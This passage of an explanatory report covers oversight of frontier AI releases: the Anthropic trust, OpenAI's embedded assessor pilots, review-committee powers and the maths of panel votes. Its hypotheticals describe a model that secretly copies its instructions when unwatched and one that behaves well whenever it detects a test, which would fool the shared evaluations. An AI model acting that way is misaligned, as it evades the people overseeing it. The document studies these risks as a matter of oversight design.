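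An external board is a separate legal entity that works with the company under a contract. It can enforce that contract in court, but only if the company cannot easily cancel it. An internal board is part of the company, like the DeepMind committee that had a key role in releasing AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. The independence of either kind of board depends on who appoints its members, who can remove them, who pays for its work, whom else the members serve, and who can amend its charter.

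### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has no direct power over safety decisions. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of stock, Class T, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leadership, and the charter entitles them to advance notice of certain major board actions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

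If Anthropic had built the model in the invented case, the trustees could have urged the company to wait until someone could explain the file. If the board had still allowed the release, the trustees could only have replaced directors and hoped that the new ones reversed it. That is a drastic step to take over one model, and it might well come too late. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly either.

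Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which has no vote. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could fill the empty seat with an AI safety specialist.

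The trust may need the founders' cooperation to choose four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright and nominates the seventh, who could cast the deciding vote. Appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Head Topics used AI to compile its account from a CTV News report, so these details need checking against the filing.

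Yoshino and Lemos report that trustees serve one-year terms, and they would prefer fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. When terms are that short, the other trustees can remove a troublesome colleague by not renewing the appointment. But because the trustees decide on renewals themselves, they are better protected from the company than if management reappointed them each year.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks strong on financial independence. Its Class T share pays no dividends and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a launch is late. But they need staff, lawyers and technical advisers to question the company's claims, and whoever controls that budget has influence over them. Meta addressed this problem by putting the Oversight Board's funding, initially $130 million, into an irrevocable trust.

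At least two of the trustees also run other organisations, which limits the time they can give to Anthropic. The directors they elect have a more serious conflict. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A director the trust elects may therefore lawfully give weight to the revenue Anthropic would lose by waiting. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must disregard shareholders' interests when they decide safety matters.

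The weakest point may be the charter. Before the listing, Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an online analysis of the charter at that time, quotes these provisions. It also found that the charter gave the trust five days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half the votes, but could not establish whether that was enough protection. The trust's governing agreement is not public, and Yoshino and Lemos describe the stockholders' override powers as "little-understood".

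### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but public investors can't outvote the trust or the founders. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

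Employees also received a class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is supposed to check the work of most of the people who can overrule it. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace all the directors at once.

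Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. So the trust's power to elect directors, which was meant to make the board more independent, has also allowed an executive to help choose its members. Anthropic has set up a separate safety and risk committee of two outsiders: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

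Commercial pressure comes from spending commitments as well as shareholders. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the offering, but The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. A long pause would reduce revenue while those bills still came due. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the filing warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

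### Borrowing protection from government

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that an independent board is not enough, because it depends on what the company's safety staff tell it. He notes that OpenAI's leadership appointed the internal safety advisory group, that the group's membership rotated every year, and that nothing protected its members from removal. A chief executive could therefore influence what the board heard without interfering with the board itself.

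Caputo models his proposal on independent government agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on securities it owns. Caputo would give a developer's safety teams similar protection from removal, have the board ratify their appointment, and pay them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow companies down.

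Since he wrote, the Supreme Court has removed much of the legal basis for such agencies. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, it held 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history. It voted 5–4 to let Governor Lisa Cook keep her post while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

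The ruling concerns federal officials, so it does not stop a company from promising to dismiss its own reviewers only for cause. But it would affect a federal commission that licensed AI models. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and that the president must be able to remove those who exercise it. Congress therefore probably can't protect the members of a federal body from dismissal if that body can block a release.

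Congress has other ways to limit presidential control of a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set a quorum, which would give the Senate some leverage because it can refuse nominees. Congress could also require a supermajority vote. Most such commissions give the president's party a bare majority of seats, so a supermajority would need at least one vote from outside that party. Either rule would make it harder for a president to push a decision through, but also harder for the commission to decide anything.

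### Three boards that failed

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors were well protected by the standards of the five levers, since they had no duty to increase profits and investors could not vote them out. Five days later Altman was chief executive again and two of the three remaining directors who had dismissed him had resigned, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had pressed for his return, as had venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

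OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him. It also never publicly explained what he had been less than candid about, so outsiders found it hard to take its side. An order to hold back one release would have given the staff much less reason to revolt than the dismissal, which was not a safety decision about a particular model. A reviewer whose only real power is to change the leadership may never dare to use it. Anthropic's employees also own valuable equity, and its trust also has to act by changing who is in charge, although its general counsel told worried investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen there.

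Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted about a week in 2019. Google chose its members, and more than 2,000 employees petitioned to remove one of them, the president of a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council before it reviewed anything. Because Google controlled both the appointments and the charter, it took the blame for the choice of members and could end the dispute by closing the council.

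The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, did useful work for three years. Then, in June 2022, Axon announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. The board had recently voted against even a limited trial of such drones by police. Nine of its eleven members resigned, and Axon put the project on hold amid the outcry. Resigning gave the members more influence than voting had, but they could do it only once. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon's next ethics council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

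Protection against removal would not have saved any of these boards. OpenAI's directors resigned under pressure, Google abolished its whole council, and Axon's members left by choice. Such protection makes more sense for employees, as Caputo proposes. With it, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could at least have demanded to hear the cause and contest it. The boards' failures suggest other remedies: a charter that the company cannot cancel alone, a duty for the company to consult the board before announcing a product, and a power limited enough that the board can use it more than once.

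### The case against outsiders

AI reviewers need technical staff who work for them. Executives can object that outside reviewers know too little about the models and lose nothing when a launch is delayed. The first objection is often true, because a part-time member who reads a summary a few days before a vote can't effectively challenge the people who trained the model. But reviewing a system does not take the same knowledge as building it. The doctors on a drug trial's data monitoring board did not develop the drug, but they can tell when too many patients are dying because a statistician gives them the right figures.

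The complaint about delay has some merit too, because reviewers with nothing to lose from a late launch can be too cautious, just as a company that bears little of the harm tends to take too much risk. Drug review has some ways to limit that caution. A data monitoring board has to consider stopping a trial early when the drug works, as well as when it harms patients, so weighing the harm of delay is part of its job. The FDA's advisory committees usually include an industry representative, who can speak but not vote. An AI developer could have the same kind of seat on its review body and explain how waiting six more weeks would hurt its customers.

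## How does a review committee find out what it needs to know?

The reviewers in the invented case disagree largely because nobody can tell them why the model writes and then deletes its file. The company that wants to release the model employs most of the people who could help them find out. Members of parliament have much the same problem when they examine a government department, and their committees have developed a procedure to deal with it.

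### How a parliamentary inquiry works

The British House of Commons has a select committee for each main government department, made up of MPs from several parties who are not ministers. One of these committees, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in the regulation of AI training.

A committee first chooses its own question, so a minister can't steer it towards a safer one. It invites written evidence from anyone and asks the department for documents. Then it questions ministers and officials, usually in public. Outside experts also give evidence, and can tell the MPs when an official's answer was true but incomplete. The members discuss the chair's draft report in private, where they can change their minds without embarrassment, and then publish the report with their reasons and most of the evidence. If they vote on a paragraph, the minutes show who voted which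 way. A member who proposes a different report and loses can have it printed in full in the minutes. The government is supposed to reply within two months.

Committees have less power when someone refuses to cooperate. They can formally send for "persons, papers and records", but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before the culture committee. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

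Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook also refused to appear before the culture committee, but it obtained his company's emails. In November 2018 it learned that Ted Kramer, whose software company was suing Facebook in California, was visiting London and had documents from the lawsuit. Parliament's serjeant at arms went to his hotel, and Kramer handed over the documents after a warning that he risked a fine or even prison. The committee published about 250 pages, which were particularly useful because Facebook had not chosen what the MPs would see.

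In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London studied what governments did with the recommendations of seven select committees between 1997 and 2010. They found that the government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for significant changes also succeeded.

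This is a respectable record for bodies that can only advise. But the figure is a poor measure of the committees' influence, because a committee can raise its success rate by asking for things the government already plans to do. Russell and Benton thought much of the committees' influence never appeared in the count, because officials prepared decisions more carefully when they expected to have to explain them to MPs. An AI company's staff might do the same if they knew a reviewer would later read their reasoning.

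### A standing committee of engineers

MPs have few staff and move from one subject to another. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a better model for technical questions. In June 1956 an earlier version of the committee advised that there was not enough information to show that Fermi 1, a planned reactor near Detroit, would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld the report and approved construction two months later. After one of the commissioners told Congress what the report contained, Congress passed a law in 1957 that made the committee permanent and required it to review every application to build or run a power reactor. The law also requires the committee's reports to be public, except for classified information. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

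The committee can have up to 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists, who serve four-year terms. Its permanent staff work for the committee, not for the officials who assess applications. Smaller groups of members go through the technical documents before the full committee meets. The committee then publishes its conclusions in a letter, and members who disagree can add comments under their own names. The commission's staff reply in writing to explain what they will do.

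In 2020 the committee pressed the reactor company NuScale about boron, which plants dissolve in cooling water to slow the nuclear reaction. After some accidents, water with too little boron might have flowed back into the core and restarted the reaction. NuScale changed the design. A part-time reviewer working from the company's slide presentation would probably have missed this problem.

The committee cannot refuse a licence, and the commission appoints its members. An executive order in 2025 also told the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. Even at that minimum, applications reach the committee automatically, an arrangement AI reviewers mostly lack. OpenAI, for example, has not promised to send its safety bodies every decision to move a model to the next stage.

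### Putting dissent in writing

Even a committee with good staff may not hear from an employee who thinks a decision is wrong. In January 2003, insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the decision not to get them wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. Investigators found that managers had expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe.

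NASA later created a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or formally dissent. After a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. A more senior manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. The outcome goes into the project's records. Safety staff and engineers also have a line of command separate from the managers responsible for the schedule.

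A launch can go ahead despite a dissent. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended that the shuttle Discovery stay on the ground until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections on the launch paperwork but accepted his decision, because the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right about the risk. But unlike the managers responsible for Columbia, he knew who disagreed and why when he made the decision.

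OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and it tells managers to take those concerns seriously and pass them on. Both provisions would help a researcher who was worried about the unexplained file. NASA's process asks more of managers, because the researcher could also insist on a written answer, which the review body could read before voting.

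### What embedded evaluators can see

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic promised evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding had not yet been settled.

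OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, as it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so part of its time falls over Christmas. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, will study a single training run. Goodfire, which develops tools for looking inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

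| Evaluator | What it examines | Who pays | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture and Faculty, at Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Anthropic | Reporting standards were unsettled at the start |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
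| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unpaid | OpenAI's general principles allow redaction requests and time to fix problems |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing costs | A report on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

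Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR and Transluce could accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. The critics object less to Accenture's fee than to its other business with Anthropic, since a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the developer.

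The assessors at OpenAI will see far more than an outsider who tests a finished model. Transluce can read many transcripts from earlier training and tests, as well as raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can choose what to look for within the training run it assesses, and can sample earlier versions of the model and the records of OpenAI's monitors. These records might show when in training a behaviour began, which could help explain cases like the unexplained file.

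Talking to OpenAI's staff is harder. Apollo can speak with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee who wants to warn the assessors therefore has to accept that the company will find out. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI describes Transluce as having access to "researchers who can provide context", according to thezvi, but researchers who can explain a test may not be free to discuss what worries them.

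Anthropic's promise is broader than what OpenAI has agreed to, but harder to check. OpenAI's assessors have published detailed terms, so outsiders can at least see where the work falls short of them. Anthropic's earlier dealings with METR suggest that the way findings are published will need attention there too. METR assessed, without pay, how far Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

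### Who settles a dispute?

OpenAI's announcement of the pilots, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes a protocol on "oversight and dispute resolution". Transluce says that under its own agreement, a disagreement about access, redactions or any other condition goes first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take the disagreement to OpenAI's executives and the SSC. It can also raise concerns directly with the SSC.

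Transluce can request more access at any time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes about redactions go through the same stages, ending with the SSC. Transluce is allowed to say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

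Nobody outside OpenAI has a formal say at any stage of this procedure. The SSC, which comes last, probably still shares most of its members with the company's board. The terms Transluce published also set no deadline for an answer. A dispute that took three weeks to resolve would use up half of a six-week pilot.

The arrangement does let the SSC learn more. It will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, and Infobae reports that the committee can see full reports and talk directly to the assessors, so it will depend less on briefings from management. If OpenAI withheld a document from Transluce, it would find it harder to refuse the committee, but the committee would have to be willing to ask.

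### "Employee-like" access

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company used the principles to invite assessors to challenge its assumptions and examine whether teams had followed the conditions in their own safety cases.

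The November agreements are more modest. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although its September principles had called for something close to that. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

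OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

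That is fair compared with OpenAI's earlier practice. A year before, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about the company's models' capabilities and safeguards. The pilots go well beyond that. But judged by the access an employee has, OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, because the assessors can't ask staff awkward questions without permission or read the discussion that led to a decision, as an employee can.

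The disagreement had not ended by December. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of one model's training. An OpenAI employee who goes by "roon" replied that this part covered the full training of a frontier model. Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. Elbadil's report is second-hand. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to say whether training rewarded subversion in one model, but not much about how models behave in internal use.

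### Six days on site

In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, reviewers had good access but little time. Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the three had two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

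There was too much material for three people to read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details, or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The investigators still established a good deal about the scale of the attack, so a short visit is much better than none. But investigators in a hurry have to choose which records to read only in summary, and they may not discover which of those choices were mistakes. They also have little time to follow up when an answer turns out to be incomplete. The three investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them, while Apollo's six people will have about 500 if they work full-time for four months.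 The extra time won't make up for missing records, but it would let Apollo read more of the originals and check its software's output.

### The three dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

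Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much with outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

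OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it never dismisses anyone for that. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its commitment to outside assessors.

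Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't lawfully or decently publish, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, though for less than METR had wanted.

The two accounts agree that contact with outside safety organisations was at least part of the matter. OpenAI's policy against retaliation does not resolve the dispute, because OpenAI says it fired the researchers for mishandling information, not for raising concerns. Employees therefore need to know exactly which information they may not share before they speak to an assessor. The researchers' letter asked for such rules, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the clarity of those rules a key early test.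 OpenAI could also give dismissed safety staff written reasons and let someone outside their chain of command review the evidence in confidence. That would protect employees from being dismissed on a pretext and make a justified dismissal easier to believe.

### What the five reviewers should be able to demand

In the invented case, the unexplained file might be harmless. A model that can keep only a limited amount of text in view may copy its instructions so that it doesn't lose them during a long task, and then tidy up. It would be much more worrying if the model made the copy mainly when it expected nobody to be watching, or if the copy left out the instructions that restrict it. The tests the model has already passed can't distinguish between these explanations, so the reviewers need other evidence. At a minimum, they should have the right to:

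1. read the whole safety case, including test results the company left out and earlier drafts that reached a different conclusion;
2. see complete records of the tasks in which the model made the file, including its chain of thought, and a random sample of tasks in which it did not;
3. have a technical expert of their own run new tests on the model and on earlier versions from its training, with enough computing power and time to repeat them;
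4. choose which employees to interview, and speak with them in private;
5. search internal messages and incident reports about the file, and about similar behaviour in earlier models;
6. receive any written dissent from staff, unedited, with management's answer;
7. publish their decision, their reasons and any disagreement among them, along with a list of what the company refused to provide;
8. receive a written reply from the company by a fixed date.

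The records and the new tests would probably do the most to settle the argument. If earlier versions of the model made the file only when they were running out of space, the two members who want to block the release might change their minds. If the model stopped making it whenever the tests mentioned monitoring, the two who want to approve the release would find approval harder to defend. The fifth member, who wants to wait, could specify which result the committee should wait for.

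The company should not be able to gain from handing over documents late, so any deadline for the reviewers should start when the last requested document arrives, and the company should not release the model before then. Reviewers could then delay a launch indefinitely by asking for more documents, so they should have to explain how each request bears on the decision. Someone other than the company should settle disputes about relevance within a few days.

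### Secrecy and security

These rights would increase the risk that a developer's secrets reach competitors or attackers. Internal messages also contain personal information, and employees may write less candidly if they expect an outsider to read them.

Most of these dangers come from copying or publishing information, so a company can reduce them without denying reviewers access to that information. Reviewers can work in the company's offices on its machines, as Transluce's staff will, and test a model without having a copy of its weights. The company can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, provided it can't reject someone for being critical. A search of messages limited to one subject and period is less intrusive than permanent access to Slack, and would be enough for a decision about one model. Some risk would remain, but the company already accepts a similar risk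 with every researcher it employs.

Keeping secrets from the public is easier to justify than keeping them from the reviewer. The reactor committee publishes its reports, apart from classified material. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, also reads secret evidence and publishes reports with some passages removed. It has to state in each report whether anything is missing. An AI review body could give the company a full report and publish a shorter one that marks each removal and explains it.

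The UK prime minister decides what the Intelligence and Security Committee must leave out of its reports, and the committee's report on Russia shows the danger of giving the reviewed party that control. The committee sent the report to the prime minister for clearance in October 2019. He did not clear it before the general election that December, and it came out in July 2020. An AI developer with the same power could delay an unfavourable report until after a launch without redacting anything. The company should have a few weeks at most to request redactions and fix dangerous flaws, and someone outside the company should decide any request the reviewers contest.

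## How many reviewers must agree?

After the five reviewers in the invented case have read the records and seen the new tests, they still have to vote. If approval takes three votes, the company only has to persuade the member who wants to wait. If approval takes four, the company also has to persuade one of the two who would block the release. Requiring more votes makes false approvals rarer and false blocks more common. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how much worse one mistake is than the other.

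### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem describes how likely a majority vote is to pick the correct one of two possible answers. It assumes that every member of the group has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than one half, and that members err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under those assumptions, a majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, a panel of three that decides by majority is right 90 per cent of the time, a panel of five 94 per cent and a panel of eleven 99 per cent.

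By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than the individual reviewers when each does worse than chance. Five reviewers who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach the right majority decision only 32 per cent of the time. Majority voting can also reduce accuracy when reviewers differ in ability. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time should decide alone rather than vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, because they can outvote her and the panel is right only 79 per cent of the time.

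Critics of jury theorems often doubt that political and moral questions have correct answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Whether a model is safe enough is partly such a question, because people differ over how much risk to accept. A regulator or a developer's policy can set the acceptable risk before the vote, so that the reviewers only have to judge whether the model exceeds it.

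### Five independent reviewers

Suppose each of the five reviewers is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, each has a 20 per cent chance of approving it by mistake. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the chances of a mistaken approval are:

- exactly three approve: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
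- exactly four approve: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- all five approve: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

If three votes are enough to release the model, all of these outcomes lead to release, and their probabilities add up to 5.8 per cent. If four votes are needed, only the last two outcomes do, and their combined probability is 0.7 per cent.

Under simple majority, a safe model is blocked if three or more reviewers wrongly reject it, which again has a 5.8 per cent chance. If approval takes four votes, two wrong rejections are enough to block the model. The chance of exactly two is 10 × 0.2² × 0.8³ = 0.2048, which raises the total chance of a false block to 26 per cent. Under unanimity, a safe model passes only if all five reviewers judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

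| Votes needed to approve | False approvals (share of unsafe models) | False blocks (share of safe models) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

A charter has to specify whether four votes are needed to approve a release or to block it. If a body can only block releases and needs four votes to do so, two approvals are enough to let a release go ahead. The error rates then swap, so the body lets through 26 per cent of unsafe models and stops 0.7 per cent of safe ones.

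### Where to set the bar

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that simple majority voting makes the fewest errors if the reviewers are independent and equally accurate, and if the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. But the proof gives every error the same weight, and most models that reach a review body are probably safe, so the two answers would not be equally likely.

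To allow for both points, the body can treat each vote as evidence. Call a reviewer's accuracy p. A reviewer approves a safe model with probability p and an unsafe one with probability 1 − p, so each approval multiplies the odds that the model is safe by p/(1 − p). Each rejection divides the odds by the same amount. An approval and a rejection therefore cancel out, and only the difference between them matters:

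odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (p/(1 − p))^(approvals − rejections)

Approval is the better choice when the probability that the model is unsafe, times the cost of a false approval, is less than the probability that it is safe, times the cost of a false block. Rearranging gives the rule:

approve if the odds of safety > cost of a false approval ÷ cost of a false block

Suppose each of five reviewers is right 80 per cent of the time, so p/(1 − p) is 4. Suppose also that nine in ten models that reach the body are safe, which makes the starting odds of safety 9 to 1. If a false approval does 100 times as much harm as a false block, the body should approve a model only when those odds exceed 100 to 1. A vote of three to two leaves one net approval and raises the odds to 9 × 4, or 36 to 1, which is too low. A vote of four to one leaves three net approvals and raises the odds to 9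 × 4³, or 576 to 1. The best rule is therefore to require four approvals out of five.

Out of 1,000 such models, 900 would be safe and 100 unsafe. A simple majority would approve about six of the unsafe models and block 52 of the safe ones. Requiring four of five votes would approve fewer than one unsafe model on average but block 236 safe ones. Requiring unanimity would approve almost no unsafe models but block 605 safe ones. If a false block counts as 1 and a false approval as 100, the totals are about 631 for simple majority, 304 for four of five and 608 for unanimity. Unanimity does almost as badly as simple majority because it blocks so many safe models.

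Developers could fairly complain about 236 needless blocks. Better evidence would help them more than requiring fewer votes for approval. If access to records and new tests raised each reviewer's accuracy to 90 per cent, a four-of-five rule would block only 8 per cent of safe models, and false approvals would also fall.

The starting odds matter as much as the costs. If only half of all models with unexplained behaviour like the copied file were safe, a vote of four to one would give odds of 64 to 1 that the model is safe, and the body would need all five votes.

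### When all five trust the same test

Reviewers can make the same mistake without speaking to one another, because they read the same reports and learned the same methods. Suppose that in 5 per cent of unsafe cases a trusted test wrongly clears the model, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and all five reviewers believe the result. In the other 95 per cent, the reviewers err independently, as before.

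False approvals then rise to 10.5 per cent under simple majority, 5.6 per cent under four of five and 5.03 per cent under unanimity. Any rule that releases a model when all five reviewers approve it will let through at least 5 per cent of unsafe models. Adding a hundred reviewers or a second panel would not lower that minimum if they read the same test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that a group's judgement cannot be more reliable than the evidence its members share.

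The shared test also changes what a unanimous vote means.

| Vote | Odds of safety if errors are independent | Odds of safety with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
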